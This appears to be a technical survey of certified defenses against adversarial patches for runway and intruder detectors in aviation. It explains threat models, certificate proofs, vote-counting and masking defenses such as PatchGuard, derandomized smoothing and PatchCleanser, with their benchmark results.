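# Certified defenses against adversarial patches on runway and intruder detectors

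## Runway and intruder detectors, patch attacks and what a certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to mislead a vision model. In the physical world it may be a sticker, a poster or a pattern on a screen. A certified defense against patches comes with a proof that, on a given image, no patch up to a stated size can cause a stated failure. Researchers published the first such defense in 2019, for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Certified defenses for object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, followed in 2021.

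Aviation uses object detectors for two tasks in which missing an object could lead to a crash. A runway detector draws a box around the runway in a forward-facing camera image during approach. An intruder detector finds other aircraft in an onboard camera image so that its own aircraft can avoid a collision.

### What the two detectors do

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based landing system with three stages. First, a neural network computes a box around the runway. The system then crops the image to that box, and a second stage finds key points in the crop, typically the four corners of the runway and some of its contour lines. The third stage uses the key points to calculate the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the runway. Ordinary geometry can do this without machine learning.

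LARD 2.0 is a dataset of about 110,000 synthetic images for training and testing the box-drawing stage. It covers the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m along-track before the runway threshold (the start of the landing surface) and assumes good weather.

If the detector misses the runway, there is nothing to crop and the system has no pose to report. That failure is noticeable because those on board expect a runway to be there. At an airport with parallel runways, the failure could be harder to notice, because a patch that hides only the intended runway may leave a box around its neighbour. The later stages would then compute an accurate pose relative to the wrong runway.

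*AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) describes a full system for detecting and avoiding intruders and provides a simulator for it. At each time step, a camera on the aircraft takes an image, a perception system looks for other aircraft and estimates their state, and a controller chooses an advisory, which is either to climb or descend at some rate or "clear of conflict". Aircraft already detect each other by radar, transponders and position broadcasts. The camera adds redundancy and replaces the pilot's visual lookout.

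In the simulator, the controller receives an intruder's state only if the detector has found the intruder. When the detector misses an aircraft, the controller receives the same input as when no aircraft is there. That is also its input for most of an uneventful flight, so nothing prompts anyone to doubt it. Smyers and colleagues count the resulting near mid-air collisions, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A miss in a single frame probably matters little if the next frame corrects it, but a patch painted on the intruder would be present in every frame.

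### What the attacker may do

The usual formula for a patch attack, given for instance by Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, is

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image and x′ is the attacked one. The mask p is a grid the same size as the image, with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker can choose any content δ for the patch, but the image outside the patch stays unchanged.

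A threat model must specify which masks the attacker may use. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses R for the set of allowed regions, which determines the number of patches and their shape, size and possible locations. For example, R could be every square covering 1% of the pixels, anywhere in the image. The attacker picks one region from R, can fill it with any pixel values, and knows the model and the defense in full. Patch size is given as the patch fraction, which is the patch's area divided by the image's area. On a square image, a square patch with a patch fraction of 1% is a tenth as wide as the image.

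Allowing any δ gives the attacker more freedom than a physical patch has. A real patch has to work despite printing, distance and changing light, and attackers train for this by averaging over random scales, rotations and positions. A proof that holds for every δ also covers the patch as distorted by these conditions, as long as the attack changes nothing outside the patch region. It would not cover glare from a bright screen that spills beyond that region.

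However, Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover the entire object, since no person or machine can detect something completely invisible. This condition matters little for a car in a street photograph but is much more restrictive for a distant aircraft a few pixels across.

A hiding attack makes a detector miss an object. Other attacks add boxes where there is no object, shift or stretch the boxes around real objects, or change their labels. Sharma and colleagues describe an early attack on detectors, DPatch, which targeted box position and object class at the same time.

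Certified defenses for detectors have concentrated on hiding attacks. Xiang and Mittal (2021) justify this choice in *DetectorGuard*, the first of these defenses, with an example from road traffic. A self-driving car that misses an oncoming car may hit it, while one that mistakes a car for a pedestrian will still stop. The argument also applies well to intruders, though a false intruder could cause a needless climb. It is weaker for runways, because a false box around a taxiway or a straight road would go on to the key-point stage like any other box, and a certificate against hiding does not protect against false boxes. Label changes are not a separate concern for the LARD detectors, which have only one class, "runway".

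### What a certificate is

In their survey of the field, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, put the goal in one line:

F(x′) = O(x) for all x′ in A(x)

F is the defended model, O(x) is the correct output for image x, and A(x) is the set of all attacked images the threat model allows. A certificate is a proof that this line, or a weaker version of it, holds for one particular x.

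A certificate differs from ordinary testing because it holds for all the attacks it covers. A tester runs known or newly devised attacks and reports how many failed. But a colour patch of only 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 levels in each of three channels, can take 256 to the power of 300 forms at a single position, a number with 723 digits. No one can test them all, and an attacker who has read about the defense will look for patches the testers did not try. According to Xiang and Mittal, the only published defense of a detector against patches before DetectorGuard dealt with a patch in the corner of the image, made by an attacker who did not adapt to the defense.

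A certificate applies to only one image and one set R and, for detectors, to one object in that image. It also covers any patch that fits inside a certified region, so a certificate for a 1% square covers a circular patch of about 0.79%. Each new video frame is a new image and needs its own proof.

For ObjectSeeker, Xiang and colleagues compute certificates on clean test images, using the true position of each object. In operation, only the defended detector runs, without the true positions or any information about whether a patch is already in view. The certificates are therefore test-set statistics gathered before deployment, and pilots do not see them.

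*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to close this gap for classifiers. It proves that existing masking-based recovery methods, which cover parts of the image and compare the predictions, can never certify an image on which a patch has already succeeded. The paper's new method can, and it reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with patches 16 pixels wide.

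### Recovery, alerts and what an alert costs

Certified recovery, the stronger guarantee, means that the output stays correct despite the patch. Certified attack detection guarantees only that the system either answers correctly or raises an alert. ("Detection" here means noticing the attack, not detecting objects.) DetectorGuard offers the weaker guarantee. For a certified object, it either finds at least part of the object or raises an alert. ObjectSeeker offers certified recovery and never raises an alert.

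Alerts have two known problems. They also occur on clean images, and causing them may be enough for an attacker. Xiang and colleagues point out in the survey that a certificate of attack detection does not stop an attacker from forcing the system to alert and withhold its answer every time.

How bad that is depends on where the aircraft is. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) sets out what must happen when part of a system for automatic landing in very low visibility fails, though it was not written for camera pipelines. A "fail operational" system has enough redundancy to finish the landing after any single failure. Its operator sets an alert height of 200 feet above the runway or lower. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew must break off the approach; below it, the aircraft can land using the remaining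 parts. A "fail passive" system only guarantees that a failure will not take the aircraft off its path. After a failure at any point down to touchdown, the FAA requires a missed approach unless the pilot judges it safer to continue.

A camera pipeline that responds with an alert no longer provides the runway's position. Without an independent source of guidance, it is at best fail-passive. This can happen late in the approach. The approach cone in LARD 2.0 aims at a point 305 m beyond the threshold. On a 3° path to that point over level ground, the aircraft passes 200 feet about 860 m before the threshold and is down to roughly 100 feet at 280 m, where the dataset's approach segment ends. At a typical jet approach speed of 70 m/s, it covers the distance between those two points in about eight seconds.

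The manoeuvre that follows, a go-around, is normal but carries risk. FlightGlobal puts its frequency at one to three per 1,000 flights. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) found from crews' reports that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Loss of control is also more likely during a go-around than in other phases of flight.

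According to the same study, crews go around far too rarely, and deciding to go around could have prevented 83% of the runway excursions it considered. An alert about a real attack may therefore be worth having. But if a defense raised a false alert on one approach in a hundred, and every alert led to a go-around, there would be ten more go-arounds per 1,000 flights, bringing the total to between four and eleven times the current number.

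One approach in a hundred is also a demanding target because benchmarks count false alerts per image. The flight from 6,000 m to 280 m takes about 80 seconds, which at ten images a second is about 800 images. If errors were independent, a false alert rate of one image in a thousand would cause a false alert in more than half of all approaches. Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, and a sensible system would wait for several alerts in a row, but the estimate shows roughly how far a good benchmark score can be from a usable landing aid.

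For an intruder detector, missing location is more of a problem than timing. An alert without a bounding box doesn't give the controller the other aircraft's location, which it needs to choose between climbing and descending.

### How detectors and certificates are scored

Predicted boxes rarely match the true boxes exactly, so detectors are scored by overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box counts as correct if its label matches and its IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. A detector gives each box a confidence score and keeps only boxes that reach a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff usually raises recall but reduces precision. Average precision (AP)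 summarizes this tradeoff by averaging precision over all levels of recall.

The choice of IoU threshold considerably affects AP. One runway detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained has an AP of 96.7% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 81.2% at 0.75. Both figures measure clean accuracy, which is performance on images without a patch. For a certified defense, the relevant comparison is with the clean accuracy of its base detector, the undefended model on which it is built.

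Certificates against hiding use a more lenient measure, IoA (intersection over area), which is the share of the true object's box that the predicted box covers. Suppose a runway's true box measures 100 by 40 pixels and a predicted box of 200 by 80 pixels contains it entirely. The overlap is 4,000 pixels and the two boxes together cover 16,000, so the IoU is 0.25 and an AP calculation would count the prediction as an error. The IoA is 1, the maximum, as it would be for a box around the whole image.

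ObjectSeeker certifies an object if, for any patch, some output box with the right label has an IoA above a threshold T. In their main results, Xiang and colleagues set T to 0, so any overlap is enough. This suits a detector meant to avoid overlooking pedestrians, but it would be of limited use to the landing pipeline, where a box around a sliver of runway leaves most of the runway's corners outside the crop.

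Certified recall is the share of real objects for which a certificate holds. Because it rises as the detector finds more objects on clean images, authors report it at a fixed clean recall, for instance 0.8. They also report it separately for three patch locations, which Xiang and colleagues define as follows:

- An over-patch has at least one pixel inside the object's box.
- A far-patch keeps a distance from the object of more than 10% of the image height along the vertical axis and more than 10% of the image width along the horizontal one.
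- A close-patch is anything in between.

Over-patches are the hardest case. In the ObjectSeeker experiments, certified recall against a patch at any location was identical to certified recall against over-patches. A pattern painted on the runway surface or on an intruder's fuselage is an over-patch. A tarpaulin in a field beside the approach path may count as close or far, depending on the camera's position.

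Most certified defenses, as Xiang and colleagues note in the survey, deal with one small patch covering about 2% of the image, whereas a patch fixed in the scene fills more of the image as the vehicle moves towards it. The questions for aviation are therefore how large a fraction of the image a patch could cover with the certificate still holding, for a runway at each distance along the approach or for an aircraft seen from another aircraft, and how much AP on clean images the defended detector would lose in exchange.

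## Proofs that limit a patch's influence: small receptive fields and derandomized smoothing

The first certified defense against patches calculated the range of values that each part of a network could take if an attacker controlled the patch. These ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method worked only on very small images. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide, it certified 30.3% of images against 5-by-5-pixel patches. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) notes that the paper introducing the method described it as "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

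The defenses that followed use a network to classify many small pieces of the image separately, then combine the results, so that each piece contributes something like a vote. A patch can alter the results only for the pieces it overlaps, and geometry limits how many pieces that can be. If the correct class leads by more than those pieces could change, no patch can overturn it. The proof does not depend on how the network works internally, because it assumes that the attacker controls the result for every overlapped piece.

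All the defenses described below are image classifiers. Some of the later defenses for detectors use the same counting.

### How many features a patch can touch

A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of features, each a list of numbers describing one area. The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50, a standard example, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the 224-pixel images the network usually processes. Even a small patch can therefore influence most features. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) tested this with patches covering 3% of each ImageNet photograph. The share of features that pointed to a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the images.

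BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 with much smaller receptive fields. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built it to make a network's decisions easier to explain, not to make them secure. BagNet uses 1×1 convolutions in place of many of ResNet-50's 3×3 convolutions, which mix each feature with its neighbours. This reduces the receptive field to 33, 17 or 9 pixels, depending on the version. The network computes a score for every class from each feature, then averages the scores over the whole grid. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring for 80.5% of ImageNet images with 17-pixel fields and 87.6% with 33-pixel fields.

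The number of features a patch can touch follows from three lengths: the patch width p, the width r of the receptive field, and the stride s, which is the distance between the starting points of neighbouring fields. Suppose the patch covers columns a to a + p − 1. A field that starts at column t covers columns t to t + r − 1, so it overlaps the patch exactly when t lies between a − r + 1 and a + p − 1. There are p + r − 1 whole numbers in that range, and a field starts at only every s-th column. Along one axis, the patch therefore touches at most

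w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features, where the brackets mean rounding up.

For a patch 32 pixels wide and a BagNet with r = 17 and s = 8, this gives 48/8 = 6. On a 224-pixel image, that BagNet has a 26 by 26 grid of 676 features. The patch covers 2% of the image and touches at most 6 by 6, or 36 features, which is 5.3% of the grid. The second percentage is larger because a feature counts as touched even if its receptive field overlaps the patch by only one pixel.

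### Why averaging is unsafe, and two ways to repair it

An attacker who controls only 36 of 676 features can still change the prediction, because BagNet's scores have no upper limit. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by one point in each of the 640 untouched features. If the attacker makes the runner-up lead by 18 points in each of the other 36, the runner-up wins by 648 points to 640. Xiang and colleagues found that patch attacks on ordinary networks do work this way, producing abnormally large scores for the wrong class.

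Clipped BagNet, published in 2020, limits what each feature can contribute. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the defense replaces every score u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. At each feature the patch touches, an attacker can at most lower the correct class's score to −1 and raise a rival's to 1, a difference of 2. If the patch touches 36 features, the total difference is at most 72, so the certificate holds if the correct class leads by more than 72 in the untouched features.

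PatchGuard goes further and removes suspicious features from the total. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, slides a window of w by w features across the grid, and drops the features in the window with the highest total score. It then outputs the class with the highest remaining total.

The proof first bounds the score of a rival class. Let t be the rival's total score outside the patch's window on the clean image, which the attacker cannot change, and let e be the total that the attacker creates inside the window. PatchGuard removes the window with the highest total, e′. Since the patch's own window is one of the candidates, e′ is at least e. The rival's remaining total is t + e − e′, which is at most t however high the attacker raises the scores inside the patch's window.

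In the worst case for the correct class, the attacker sets all of that class's scores inside the patch to zero, and PatchGuard then drops its highest-scoring remaining window. The certificate holds if the correct class still outscores every other class after both losses, wherever the patch is. For example, if the correct class has a total of 100 points, with 30 in the patch's window and 20 in the highest-scoring window elsewhere, it keeps 50, so a rival with 40 points outside the patch cannot win.

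Removing features barely lowers accuracy when the evidence for a class is spread over the image. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, removing a 6 by 6 window of features lowered the average accuracy of the 17-pixel BagNet from 95.9% to 95.8%. PatchGuard had a clean accuracy of 95.0% on the same set and certified 86.7% of images against 2% patches. It certified 91.4% of images on photographs of cats and dogs, but only 26.0% on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Aviation images contain few classes, which should help, but a runway or an aircraft usually fills much less of the image than a cat does.

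PatchGuard's window has a fixed size. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, call the resulting guarantee brittle, since a model set up for 2% patches certifies nothing against 3% patches. A larger window addresses this, and on ImageNette it certified only slightly fewer images. A window sized for 4.5% patches still certified 86.0% of images against 1% patches, compared with 89.0% for one sized for 1% patches. For a camera approaching a fixed patch, one would size the window for the largest view of the patch that the certificate has to cover.

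Receptive field size matters more as patches grow. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 6.2% of the image, PatchGuard with 33-pixel fields had a clean accuracy of 87.9% and certified 20.6% of images. Reducing the fields to 9 pixels raised the certified share to 37.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 75.0%.

### Voting over bands

Levine and Feizi's derandomized smoothing uses an ordinary network to classify an image from one vertical band at a time. Each band is b pixels wide, and everything outside it is blanked out. The method repeats this for every starting column, and bands that run past the right edge continue at the left. An image 224 pixels wide therefore has 224 bands. Each band gives one vote, and the output is the class with the most votes.

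An earlier method by the same researchers kept a random scatter of pixels instead of a band. There are too many possible scatters to try them all, so that method estimated the votes from a sample, and its certificates held only with high probability. With 224 bands, the newer defense can count every vote, so its certificate is exact and the method is called "derandomized". The better-known form of randomized smoothing adds noise to every pixel. Its guarantee covers small changes spread over the whole image but not patches, whose pixels can change without limit.

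The number of bands a patch can meet follows from the same argument as before, with the band as the receptive field and a stride of 1. A patch m pixels wide meets at most

Δ = m + b − 1

bands. In the worst case, all of these were votes for the leading class and the attacker turns them into votes for the runner-up. The leader loses Δ votes and the runner-up gains Δ, so the gap shrinks by 2Δ. If n₁ and n₂ are their vote counts on the clean image, the certificate holds when

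n₁ > n₂ + 2Δ

Levine and Feizi also allow equality when the rule for breaking ties favours the leader.

In an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide meets at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands of 19 pixels, so the leading class must be ahead by more than 100 votes. If 150 bands give "runway", 40 give "road" and the remaining 34 give no answer, the lead is 110 and the certificate holds. Even if the attacker flips 50 votes from "runway" to "road", "runway" wins by 100 to 90. The same votes certify the image against any square patch up to 36 pixels wide, or 2.6% of the image. A 37-pixel patch would require a lead of more than 110, so the proof fails. A unanimous vote of 224 to 0 would certify patches up to 93 pixels wide, or 17% of the image, the most this band width allows.

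The certificate depends on the patch's width, not its area. A full-height vertical strip 32 pixels wide covers 14% of the image but meets 50 bands, the same number as the 2% square. A horizontal strip one pixel high that crosses the whole image covers less than 0.5% of it, yet meets every band and rules out any certificate. With horizontal bands, the vertical strip would meet every band instead. Splitting a patch also helps the attacker, since two separate squares of 1% each can meet 82 bands, compared with 50 for one square of 2%. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) counts this reliance on an assumed patch size and placement among the method's main weaknesses.

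Square blocks avoid the dependence on direction. There is one block for each pixel of the image, and a patch of width m overlaps at most (m + b − 1)² blocks of width b. With 75-pixel blocks, the 32-pixel patch overlaps 22% of them, about the same share as with 19-pixel bands. But the classifier must process 50,176 blocks instead of 224 bands. Salman and colleagues also found that blocks certified up to five percentage points fewer ImageNet images than bands, even after a search for the best settings.

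Counting votes without regard to their position wastes some information. Xiang and colleagues give the example of eleven votes in a row, where every third vote is wrong, leaving eight correct. If a patch can change three neighbouring votes, the rule requires a lead of more than six, and the lead is only five. But any three neighbours include at most two correct votes, so the worst possible result is six to five and the correct class still wins. PatchGuard's masking takes position into account, and applying it to the band votes raised the share of ImageNet images certified against 1% patches from 17.7% to 19.7%.

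### Smoothed transformers

The original derandomized smoothing certified 13.9% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image, and its clean accuracy was 44.6%. It was also slow, because the network had to process the blanked-out area again for every band.

Salman and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer (ViT). A transformer cuts the image into small squares, called tokens, and each token can use information from any other, so the defense can drop the blank tokens and process only those containing part of the band. Processing 1,024 images took 149.5 seconds with a smoothed ResNet-50 and 31.5 seconds with ViT-B, a transformer more than three times the size. Using only every tenth band cut this to 3.2 seconds, compared with 0.67 seconds for an undefended ResNet-50.

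If the defense uses only every s-th band, a patch meets at most ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉ of them. (The paper's appendix prints s in place of b here, but its results fit this version.) With 19-pixel bands and a stride of 10, patches of 1% and 2% both meet at most five bands because of the rounding, so the paper reports the same certified accuracy for both.

*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) changed how the transformer is trained. Its version, ECViT, is first trained to reconstruct larger parts of the image from smaller ones, in three stages, until it has only a single band to work from. It also processes many bands in parallel, and the tokens in each band attend only to one another.

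The table gives ImageNet results in percent. For comparison, the undefended models have a clean accuracy of 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 81.8% for ViT-B.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| PatchGuard (a separate model for each patch size) | 54.1–55.1 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| Derandomized smoothing, original ResNet-50 | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
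| Smoothed ViT-B, 19-pixel bands | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 19-pixel bands, every tenth band | 68.3 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 31.4 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 37-pixel bands | 73.2 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 34.1 |
| ECViT-B, 37-pixel bands | 78.6 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 37.3 |

Only part of the improvement came from the transformer. Salman and colleagues found that the original ResNet-50 had been trained for too long and on overly narrow bands. Stopping earlier raised its certified accuracy against 2% patches to about 18%, and training on 37-pixel bands raised it to 27%. A transformer of similar size still scored six points higher.

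ECViT's advantage over Smoothed ViT is also smaller than it first appears. Chen and colleagues report a gain of about ten points in certified accuracy over a plain ViT-B with the same bands, but their plain model certified only 31.9% of images against 2% patches. Salman and colleagues had reached 38.2% with the same architecture and band width, which reduces the gain to 3.5 points. For patches covering 10% of the image, ECViT-B's certified accuracy falls to about 17%.

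### Guarantees for the top k classes

A classifier with many classes often returns a short list of the k most likely ones, and a weaker certificate can guarantee that the correct class stays on that list. For PatchGuard on ImageNet, moving from k = 1 to k = 5 raised certified accuracy against patches covering 1% of the image from 32.3% to 54.8%.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* that earlier proofs for k above 1 overestimate the attacker's power. These proofs compare the correct class with each rival separately, each time assuming that every vote the patch touches goes to that rival. With 1,000 classes, this amounts to giving the attacker 999 times as many votes as the patch controls.

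The paper illustrates the error with 17 votes, nine for "panda" and four each for "dog" and "cat". A patch touches three of the panda votes, leaving six. Either "dog" or "cat" could reach seven with three extra votes, so the older proofs conclude that "panda" might fall to third place. But the attacker has only three votes to reassign, and bringing both rivals level with "panda" would take four, two for each, so "panda" is certain to stay in the top two.

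The new method, CostCert, does this calculation for every patch position. It discards the votes that the patch touches and counts the remaining ones for each class. It then finds the smallest number of extra votes that would bring k rival classes level with the correct class. If that number is greater than Δ at every position, the certificate holds. CostCert doesn't have to try every way of distributing the extra votes, because the rivals that need the fewest are always those closest behind the correct class.

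Zhou and colleagues report certified accuracy of up to 57.3% for patches 96 pixels wide, where PatchGuard certified nothing. On a 224-pixel image, such a patch covers 18% of the area. With 19-pixel bands, it overlaps 114 of the 224 bands, which is more than half, so no vote count could guarantee that the correct class ranks first. The 57.3% must therefore be top-k accuracy for some k above 1, which is of little use to a runway detector with a single class.

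### Why clean accuracy falls

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, give the main reason that small receptive fields cost accuracy, which is that each feature receives less information. They contrast PatchGuard's 54.6% on ImageNet with the more than 80% that standard networks reach. (PatchCleanser, which masks the patch out of the image, avoids most of this loss because it keeps the large receptive fields.)

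BagNet also ignores how the pieces of an image fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a model, five unconnected wheels are stronger evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. BagNet recognized the tench, a large fish, partly by the fingers of the anglers holding it up. Ignoring arrangement is likely to be a problem for runways seen from close by. A 17-pixel piece of a runway's edge may look just like the edge of a road, and the arrangement of long lines and markings distinguishes the runway.

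A band holds more of the image than a BagNet receptive field, but only a fraction of it. With 19-pixel bands, ViT-B lost 12.4 points of clean accuracy and ResNet-50 lost 24.7. Widening the bands to 37 pixels recovered about four points of clean accuracy for ViT-B, with almost no loss of certified accuracy. The 32-pixel patch then overlaps 68 bands instead of 50, but the votes are more often correct, and the two effects roughly cancel.

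### When the object is smaller than a band or a receptive field

Lack of context matters less for a small object, which may fit entirely inside one piece, but only a few pieces contain it. An aircraft 10 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image appears in at most 28 of the 19-pixel bands. The other 196 show only sky, and if they count as votes for "no aircraft", that answer wins by a wide margin even when no patch is present.

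Letting the network abstain on empty bands solves this part of the problem. When Levine and Feizi included this option, it raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%. MNIST images are handwritten digits on a black background, so many bands are completely black. The option made little difference on CIFAR-10, where almost every band contains something. An image of an aircraft against clear sky is closer to MNIST in this respect.

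Abstention does not rescue the certificate, however. Suppose that every band containing any part of an aircraft d pixels wide votes for it and all other bands abstain, which is the best possible case. The aircraft has d + b − 1 votes and its rivals have none. The certificate then requires d + b − 1 > 2(m + b − 1), or

d > 2m + b − 1

With 19-pixel bands, an aircraft 20 pixels wide or less cannot be certified even against a one-pixel patch. To be certified against a 5-pixel patch, an aircraft must be at least 29 pixels wide.

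Accounting for the position of votes helps only if no band covers both the patch and the aircraft. The attacker can then add votes for something else but cannot remove any of the aircraft's votes, so the aircraft wins the vote if it is wider than the patch. With vertical bands, though, a patch far below the object still shares its columns. A tarpaulin on the ground short of the runway could therefore disrupt the vote as much as a pattern on the runway.

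PatchGuard has a related problem. The 10-pixel aircraft touches at most 4 by 4 features of the 17-pixel BagNet, so a window sized for 2% patches, which measures 6 by 6 features, can cover all of them. PatchGuard always drops the window with the most evidence for a class, so it would delete the aircraft even from a clean image. The same applies to any object no larger than the patch the window is meant to cover.

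DetectorGuard, for example, avoids this by counting votes within small regions instead of over the whole image. A patch on the object is still the hard case. For a small object against an empty background, the condition above depends on the size of the patch relative to the object, not on the width of the image, and no certificate is possible unless the patch is less than half as wide as the object.

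## Proofs that remove the patch by masking

Masking works with an ordinary network, whereas vote counting requires one that never processes the whole image at once. The defense blanks out a rectangle of the image before each classification. If the rectangle hides the whole patch, the remaining image contains nothing that the attacker changed. Since the defender doesn't know where the patch is, the defense has to try many rectangles and then decide which answer to trust.

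*Minority Reports*, a masking defense from 2020, could only raise an alert when the network's answers disagreed. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) showed how to always recover the correct answer for images that meet a condition on those answers. Most later masking defenses build on its method.

### Covering every position with a few masks

A covering mask set is a fixed list of masks such that, for every patch the threat model allows, at least one mask hides it completely. The simplest such set has a patch-sized mask at every position. For a 32×32-pixel patch in a 224×224-pixel image, that means 193 positions along each axis, or 37,249 masks, which is far too many to classify the image under each one.

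Larger masks reduce the number. Along one axis, a mask of width m that starts at column t hides a patch of width p if the patch starts anywhere from t to t + m − p. That is m − p + 1 positions, so the next mask can start up to m − p + 1 columns further on without leaving a gap. If s is the step between masks, the smallest safe mask width is

m = p + s − 1

For an image n pixels wide and a budget of k masks per axis, the step is

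s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

PatchCleanser normally uses k = 6 mask positions per axis. For an image n = 224 pixels wide and a patch p = 32 pixels wide, the step is 193/6, rounded up to 33, and the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. They start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, so the last mask ends at the edge of the image. The first mask hides every patch that starts in columns 0 to 32, the second hides those that start in columns 33 to 65, and so on up to column 192, the last possible start. Using the same six positions on the vertical axis gives 36 square masks.

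Each of these masks covers 8.2% of the image, four times the area of the patch. With only two masks per axis, there are four masks, each 128 pixels wide and covering a third of the image. Using fewer masks therefore saves computation but makes each one hide more of the scene.

### Two rounds of masking

A majority vote over the 36 masked images would fail, because in most positions only one mask hides the whole patch. The attacker may control the other 35 answers. PatchCleanser finds the trustworthy answer with a second round:

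1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the 36 results. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. Keep that mask in place, add every mask from the set in turn, and classify the results. If they all get the same answer, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes the network answer "road" under 35 of 36 masks, and the network answers "runway" only under the mask that hides the patch. In the second round, the defense keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn, so the patch stays hidden in every image. If the network answers "runway" for all 36 images, the defense returns "runway" instead of the majority answer from the first round.

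The certificate rests on a condition that the defender can check on the clean image x, whose correct label is y:

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all m₀, m₁ in M

M is the covering mask set, F is the undefended network, and multiplying an image by a mask blanks out the mask's rectangle. F must give the correct answer under every pair of masks in M, including each mask paired with itself, so the condition also covers single masks.

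Now let x′ be any patched version of x, and let m* be a mask that hides the patch. Under m*, the two images are identical, and they stay identical when another mask is added. A wrong answer could come only from one of the three steps:

- Step 1 returns an answer only if all masks agree. Since m* gives y, that answer must be y.
- Step 2 returns a wrong answer z only if some mask m gave z in the first round and all pairs containing m agree. Pairing m with itself gives z again, but pairing it with m* hides the patch and gives y. The pairs disagree, so m fails the test.
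- Step 3 returns a wrong answer only if y was not the most common one. But then step 2 would have tested m*, found y for every pair, and returned y.

The defense therefore returns y for every allowed patch. The proof makes no assumption about the network's internal structure, and unlike vote counting it needs no margin between the leading class and the runner-up. But the certificate requires a correct answer for every pair of masks, and the 36 masks form 666 distinct pairs, counting each mask paired with itself.

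### Accuracy and number of model calls

On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues measured 83.9% clean accuracy for PatchCleanser with a vision transformer, compared with 84.8% for the same network without a defense. They certified 66.4% of images against patches covering 1% of the image, 62.1% against 2% patches and 59.0% against 3% patches. The best certified result for smoothed transformers against 2% patches was 41.7%. On the ten-class ImageNette, PatchCleanser certified 96.4% of images against 2% patches.

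The defense depends heavily on how well the network handles blanked-out areas. The researchers trained their networks on images with two random squares removed, which raised certified accuracy from 39.4% to 78.8% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 but added only 2.7 percentage points for the transformer on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) changed only this training step and kept the two rounds of masking.

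Masking takes a lot of computation. A clean image needs 36 model calls if the predictions under all masks match, and each mask whose prediction differs from the majority adds another 36. In the experiments, an average ImageNet image took 672 milliseconds, about 40 times as long as with the undefended transformer. Using four masks instead of 36 reduced this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy against 2% patches from about 62% to 44%.

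An attack also slows the defense, since a successful patch always triggers the second round. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image contains a runway, up to 18 masks can be in the minority, so the defense makes at most 684 calls. At the undefended network's 16.7 milliseconds per call, 684 calls take about 11 seconds, in which an aircraft on approach at 70 m/s flies 800 m. Running the calls in parallel on several processors would shorten the delay.

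Xiang and colleagues also describe a second round that needs fewer model calls. It picks two masks that give different predictions, applies both together, and discards a mask whose prediction doesn't match the result. If the two-mask condition holds, a mask that hides the patch is never discarded, so the certificates are the same. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 71 calls. Clean accuracy is slightly lower because this version accepts a minority prediction more readily.

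### What the masks assume about the patch and the object

The defender has to choose the largest patch size in advance. If the real patch is larger, there may be no mask that hides it completely, and the proof no longer applies. PatchCURE, CertMask, HiCert and MRCert, described below, share this requirement.

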